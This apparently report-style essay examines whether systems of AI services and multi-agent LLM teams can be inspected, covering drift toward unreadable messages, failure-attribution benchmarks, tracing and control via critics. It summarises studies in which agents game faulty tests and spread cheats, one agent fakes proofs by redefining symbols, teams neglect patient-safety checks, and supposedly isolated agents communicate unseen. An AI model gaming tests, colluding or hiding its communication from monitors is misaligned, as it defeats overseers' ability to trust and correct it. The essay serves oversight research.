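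### Would readable interfaces lose to learned ones?

Even if readable services are easier to inspect, companies may not build them. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that AI could well be modular, but that requiring people to understand the modules and their interfaces would make it "very uncompetitive", because people aren't smart enough to understand the best ways of representing and processing information. End-to-end training, in which a whole system learns its own internal steps, was already outperforming designs that people had divided up by hand. Ngo also pointed out that if a service doesn't need to perform a known task, each lobe of the brain could count as one.

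Ngo also doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. To write his post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing.

Drexler takes the opposite view in his report. According to Shah's summary, Drexler argues that most complex tasks consist of subtasks that don't interact much, so separate services are more efficient and more general. In emails that Shah quotes, Drexler attributes the apparent advantage of unified agents to "an illusion of simplicity" that comes from hiding their mechanisms in an opaque box. Shah remained unconvinced. He expected systems of services to arrive first, and more integrated systems to gradually replace them as computing power and data increased.

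Recent work on how AI agents communicate gives Ngo some support. Agents usually send each other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods that send a model's internal numbers instead. According to Liu, a token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits, or about 2,500 tokens' worth. Much of that capacity may be useless to the receiver, though, so the likely gain is smaller.

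In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), agents that exchanged internal states outperformed both a single agent and a method based on written reasoning. Compressing the messages made the system up to 24 times faster and kept its performance competitive. The researchers call this a feasibility study, so it shows that channels people can't read can work well, but not that they will generally outperform readable ones.

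Liu notes that these methods depend on the models' architecture and are harder to secure and inspect. He recommends text when different organisations' systems have to work together or people need to oversee them. Services from different companies therefore have a reason to keep using text, much as companies adopted a common format for traces. Ngo's objection seems strongest for closely connected services inside one company, where outsiders already have the least access.

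Liu reports that the field is settling on text for final answers and justifications, and internal states for the steps in between. This is awkward for an inspector, who often needs to read the intermediate messages to find where something went wrong.

### Services that train together

A commenter under Shah's summary asked why developers had to choose between separate services and one integrated system. Suppose a language service supplies its representation of a text to a classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator. Each could send its errors back during training, so that the language service learned to produce representations that worked better for all three. Shah broadly agreed that such mixtures were possible, but thought the main problem would be that the shared representation would become more specialized and harder for people to interpret.

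A dependency graph wouldn't reveal that the messages had become unreadable, because the same services would still call each other through the same channels. Joint training could also weaken the control over information that Drexler describes. If the purchasing service trains together with a service that sees customers' names, some information about the names could reach it through the training signal, even if no message contains a name.

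Language models that start out using ordinary language can lose it when their training does too little to preserve it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had learned to communicate in human language were then trained on a task that didn't reward good language. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary language. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to play a game in which a group tries to identify an imposter. When the researchers put too little weight on staying close to natural language, the models began to output random tokens after only a few rounds of training. They also stopped improving at the game, so the random tokens were a breakdown rather than an efficient private code.

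Developers can resist the drift by penalizing departures from natural language, or by training one service while the services that read its messages stay fixed. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) reports that a fixed listener "largely prevents" shifts in meaning, because it ties the speaker to the language the listener learned from. Hyrum's law could even help, because if many existing services depend on a service's messages being ordinary English, its developers can't easily let that change.

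Keeping messages readable might reduce performance. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. They proved that this training allows the model's language to drift without limit, and that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward the model can achieve. Their results concern one model's reasoning, but the same incentive could affect messages between services if the reward depended only on the final result.

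The proof is weaker evidence about readability than it sounds, because it counts changes in the answers as drift too. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do but gives the wrong answer with probability q. Its drift is

0.9 ln(0.9 / (1 − q)) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / q).

This is zero when q is 10%, about 0.37 when q is 0.1%, and about 1.06 when q is one in a million. It grows without limit as the model gets closer to perfect, even though every word of its reasoning is still readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if wrong reasoning reliably leads to right answers, its words must have changed meaning. They don't establish how much drift a useful model needs in practice.

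Their experiments are more worrying for an inspector. When a task required something the original model couldn't already do, models drifted more if they were trained only on rewards than if they learned from examples. Training runs that began with the same model and data also drifted in different ways. A monitoring model might therefore be unable to interpret another model's text, even if both had trained on the same tasks.

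### Drexler's view after language models

Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. In 2023 he acknowledged that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his model described AI development quite well, because companies adapt general models to particular tasks. He also considered current uses consistent with his argument about transparency. But he conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument that one general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services.

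General models also make it harder to limit the information each service has. A language model that does the purchasing for a food company can't reveal a customer's name it never received. But it may have extensive knowledge of poisons, so an inspector can't assume from its job that it lacks knowledge of chemistry. Drexler argued in 2019 that a service can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task, and translation is a good example. Limits on such a service have to come from its training and permissions.

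In February 2023, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposed a more specific arrangement in which some models suggest plans, others criticize them, people choose with the models' help, and further models carry out the chosen plan in small steps. An inspector can read the plans because other components have to act on them. Drexler wrote that the plans "are not Transformer activations", which are the internal numbers of a language model. He also cautioned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", since a very capable general model could fill any of these roles.

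A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* replied that a written plan isn't enough, and that developers should also check the activations that produced it for signs of deception. If the models that carry out the plan can do only what it specifies, any harm has to come from steps that the critics can read. The critics may still fail to recognize the harm, as with the peanuts, so examining the activations could add useful evidence, although Drexler hoped to avoid having to look inside that component.

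Drexler has since put more emphasis on checks between components. In January 2025, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* recommended a "sparse, thoughtfully designed communication graph" and many different critics to make it hard for AI systems to collude against people. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later overview of his work, Drexler writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that how people organize these components can make the systems trustworthy even without a guarantee that every component is reliable.

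These checks depend on real differences between the components. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists similar actors with shared histories among the conditions that make collusion easier, and a company that fills every role with copies of one model would create that condition. Critics looking for deception may also miss failures that don't involve it. In a retry storm, every service can report accurately on its own work while the system as a whole gets almost nothing done.

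## Can people explain what systems of several AI agents do?

Developers now build multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide a task and exchange messages, usually in ordinary language. These systems are similar enough to Drexler's services that researchers can use them to test whether the messages between AI components let people explain what the group does.

Suppose four agents order dinner for a customer with a peanut allergy. A researcher agent reads the customer's profile but leaves the allergy out of its summary. A planner chooses a peanut curry, a checker approves the menu, and a buyer orders the food. Anyone who reads the profile and the messages can see what went wrong. Real logs are often much longer, and the mistakes in them are harder to recognize.

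### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer practical questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, a team of five agents called Magentic-One.

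For each failure, three experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. In symbols, if Δ(t) is 1 when correcting step t would make the attempt succeed, the cause is the step

t* = min{t : Δ(t) = 1}.

In the dinner example, this is the researcher's summary. The experts needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

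The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It was best at naming the agent when it saw the whole log at once, and best at naming the step when it read one step at a time:

| Correct answers | Assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, by guessing | 29% | 12% |
| Agent, from the whole log | 53% | 54% |
| Step, by guessing | 19% | 4% |
| Step, reading one at a time | 20% | 8% |

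The model was much better than chance at naming the agent, but for the assembled teams it was hardly better than chance at naming the step. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never named the right step.

More recent scores are higher but still modest. *DeFA* (2026) repeated the one-step-at-a-time method with three models, which identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When cases. They came within three steps in about 60% of cases, which would save an engineer a lot of reading in a 100-step log but not in a 10-step one.

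Some of the errors arose because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this gap kept developers from reliably finding the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They built a new benchmark of 220 failures with complete records. An AI agent that could search these records named the right component in 66% of cases but the right step in only 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its scores fell to 54% and 17%.

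In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network on the internal numbers a language model produces while reading a log, instead of asking the model for an answer. Their method beat the best earlier one by 6 percentage points on the assembled teams and 9 on Magentic-One. But the network only ranks the steps, so a person still has to work out what was wrong with the top-ranked one.

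### Does a failure have one cause?

These scores depend on each failure having one correct answer. Who&When would blame the researcher agent for the peanut curry. But Chen and colleagues don't count a mistake as decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it, so they would blame the checker if it was supposed to look for allergens. A developer could reasonably fix either agent, or both.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that earlier studies found models weak at this task largely because they required a single answer. It introduces a benchmark that accepts several expert views of each failure, and reports that modern models can produce explanations similar to people's. The objection to the low scores is fair, but it also means that two competent investigators may read the same complete log and disagree about the cause.

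Rerunning the system can help settle such disagreements. When Chen and colleagues let their agent rerun failed attempts with changes, its accuracy on the step rose from 30% to 33%. Reruns don't settle more partly because the systems are nondeterministic, so a useless change can look like a repair. If a correction raises a team of agents' success rate on a task from 40% to 80%, an investigator would need about 20 runs with the change and 20 without to recognize the improvement. Testing every step of a 50-step log this way would take 2,000 runs.

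Sometimes it's more useful to know what kind of failure occurred. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven multi-agent systems, which failed 41% to 87% of their tasks. Six experts read 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The researchers sorted the problems into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents misunderstanding or not informing each other, and inadequate checking of the result.

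In one log, a supervisor agent repeatedly failed to sign in to an account. The phone agent had the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't request it. In another system, which imitates a software company, the product chief agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, with no change to the underlying model.

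People can apply these categories consistently. After three rounds of discussion and revision, three experts reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o1 model, given examples, identified 77% of the problems the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the problems it reported. Cemri and colleagues used o1 to label most of their 1,642 logs. The failure rates are probably out of date, because the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The username failure could still happen with any model, because it depended on what one agent told another.

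### What an agent's trace records

Engineers have adapted distributed tracing to agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for what a span should contain when a program calls an agent. For the dinner order, the trace might look like this:

```
order dinner
|-- invoke_agent researcher       1,900 tokens read,  80 written
|   `-- execute_tool get_profile  no error
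|-- invoke_agent planner            600 tokens read, 150 written
|-- invoke_agent checker            700 tokens read,  20 written
`-- invoke_agent buyer              500 tokens read,  60 written
    `-- execute_tool place_order  no error
```

Each agent's span can also record its version, the model it used, the settings that control randomness, and why the model stopped writing. But this trace contains no reference to peanuts. The convention makes it optional to record the agent's instructions and the messages it read and wrote, and warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information. A company that leaves them out can see which agents ran but not what messages they exchanged.

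The standard is also unfinished. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, OpenTelemetry has moved it to a separate project, where its status is still "Development". TrueFoundry points out that two teams can both produce valid traces but disagree about what a call to a model means.

Developers can add more structure to a trace themselves. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) groups spans by session, phase and agent step, so an engineer can see which agent handed work to which, and at what stage. This would show that the checker ran after the planner, but not whether the checker had received the allergy information.

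*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured how much the missing content matters. It used generated traces in which a system had to update one record, A. In the faulty runs, one component passed on a reference to record B instead. Because B was a real record, later components looked it up and updated it without any error, and only the final check found that the wrong record had changed.

Five language models had to judge whether each run had failed and at which step the fault began. With full traces, they named the right step in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that Zhu and Pu matched to OpenTelemetry's conventions, the models still detected almost every failure, but none named the right step more than 0.5% of the time. Removing only the record of what each component had chosen reduced every model's accuracy at naming the right step to zero.

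The 0.5% figure is for traces without the optional messages, so a company that records those messages should do better. The faults were also artificial and all of one general kind. Still, the experiment shows that a trace can be enough to detect nearly every failure and yet be almost useless for explaining it. Zhu and Pu also made pairs of traces that looked identical but had different causes. Two of the five models named a single cause every time, even when told to check whether the evidence supported one.

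Agents' failures can also be harder to notice than a service crash. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal. Tail-based sampling, which keeps traces with errors or long delays, would discard the traces of many of these runs.

Recording every message still wouldn't fully explain why a model acted as it did. If the checker wrote "menu approved, no allergens", the log would contain the false statement but not the reason for it. The checker might have overlooked the peanuts, not been given the allergy information, or copied the phrase from an earlier approval. An engineer could rule out some of these by reading the checker's input. Asking the model to write out its reasoning may also help, but that reasoning can omit the real cause.

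### Does testing each agent predict the group?

Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that an auditor can't safely approve agents one at a time and then trust any team made from them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test. Correct code couldn't pass the test, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed or report the test. An agent could also cheat by writing code specifically to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

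Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several of Vaid's experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
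| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Someone who tested the agent alone would have concluded that it rarely cheats, which is true only in some settings. That conclusion can't support local reasoning, which requires conclusions about a part to hold wherever someone uses it.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission and also shows the agent a method that works. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label, because they don't depend on agents describing their reasons accurately. Permission seems to matter, since agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Having a method probably matters too, because many agents copied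 even rejected cheats.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The planted agent never stopped cheating, so we can't tell whether the others would have kept cheating without it, as would happen in a metastable failure. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

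The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. But The Next Web reported something similar among 100 agents at Google DeepMind, in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent redefined the symbols in an unproven conjecture so that it became trivially true. The platform automatically put every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

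In Vaid's experiments, agents learned bad behaviour from each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which nobody planted any bad behaviour. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

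They couldn't do both. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which makes the lowest possible average

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between missing cases and overspending. A single agent usually put more weight on catching cases than a team did. Each team had one manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

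On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's results alone nor a team's results on another task predicted how the team would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. One weakness is that the model labelling the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for its labels. The same differences explained the gap in the news task less well.

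Each programmer mostly did what it had been told to do. Who&When's method would have trouble with this kind of failure because it looks for one agent's mistake, and here no agent was responsible for the check. The online shop had the same problem with refunds that neither the payment team nor the shipping team was responsible for.

Several natural remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't consistently help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level for every model except Claude Opus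 4.6.

That safety lead was allowed to change files in any module. The remedy worked partly because it gave one agent a view of the whole system, which dividing the work had taken away. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### Are the messages a complete record?

There are still good reasons to inspect groups of agents. In a typical system, each agent has its own context, so it learns what another agent knows only through messages or shared files. If a company logs both, an inspector can read everything one agent could have learned from the others. Nobody has a similarly readable record of what passes between the parts of a single neural network.

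Researchers used these records in both November experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues could find agents that had noticed patients being harmed and then passed the problem on or explained it away. Vaid could change one label in a shared file and measure the effect. The Next Web's account identifies which DeepMind agent discovered the trick with symbols, and reports that the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems by 12:43.

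Separate roles can also narrow a search. In Who&When, Zhang and colleagues first had a model name the agent responsible for each of Magentic-One's failures, then looked for the mistake only among that agent's steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the mistaken step from 8% to 12%. All three of their methods also correctly identified which agent made decisive mistakes most often, though they were often wrong about individual failures. Knowing which agent fails most often may be enough for a developer deciding which one to improve.

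This advantage depends on the inspector knowing every channel the agents use to communicate. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that OpenAI agents assumed to be isolated had communicated with each other. An inspector who had read only the approved messages would not have known that the record was incomplete.

The record also has to be readable. The agents in Who&When and in Chen and colleagues' benchmark communicate in text. Agents can instead exchange internal states, which are the long lists of numbers that Liu's review covers. We can't infer from these benchmarks' scores how well anyone could explain a failure in such a system. A company could log the numbers, but an investigator couldn't tell from reading them that the allergy was missing from the researcher's summary.

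Investigators could still train another network to look for particular information in the numbers, as Drexler suggested. Vaid did something similar inside Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose internal values anyone can examine. A detector scored how strongly the model represented cheating as permitted, from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that it could cheat. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without the label averaged 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label matters, but both averages suggest that seeing a cheat at all moves the model partway towards treating it as allowed. A person reading text may notice something unexpected, but a detector like this finds only what someone trained it to look for.

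### Would a single agent be easier to diagnose?

A single agent can also produce a readable log, because it writes text and uses tools. So the fact that people can read agents' messages doesn't prove that a group is easier to explain. The closest thing to a comparison is in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which includes failures by SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. They treated its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. These are the results for the agent that could search the full records:

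| System | Failures | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (team assembled for each task) | 85 | 67% | 31% |
| Magentic-One (fixed team) | 91 | 67% | 31% |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 44 | 64% | 30% |

The differences are tiny, since one failure changes SWE-Agent's result by more than 2 percentage points. The gap was larger when a model read the log one step at a time. It found the right step in 7% of the single agent's failures and in 21% to 22% of the teams'. Teams might be easier to diagnose, but the tasks could also explain the difference, since SWE-Agent was repairing software while the teams were answering questions.

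Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which investigators diagnose failures by a single agent and by a team of agents that use the same model on the same tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues already have suitable transcripts from the sepsis and news tasks. If they hid the outcomes and asked people to explain why each program missed patients or recommended false stories, they could measure how often the explanations were right and how long people took to reach them. To check the explanations, they would have to correct the supposed cause and rerun the system many times for each failure.
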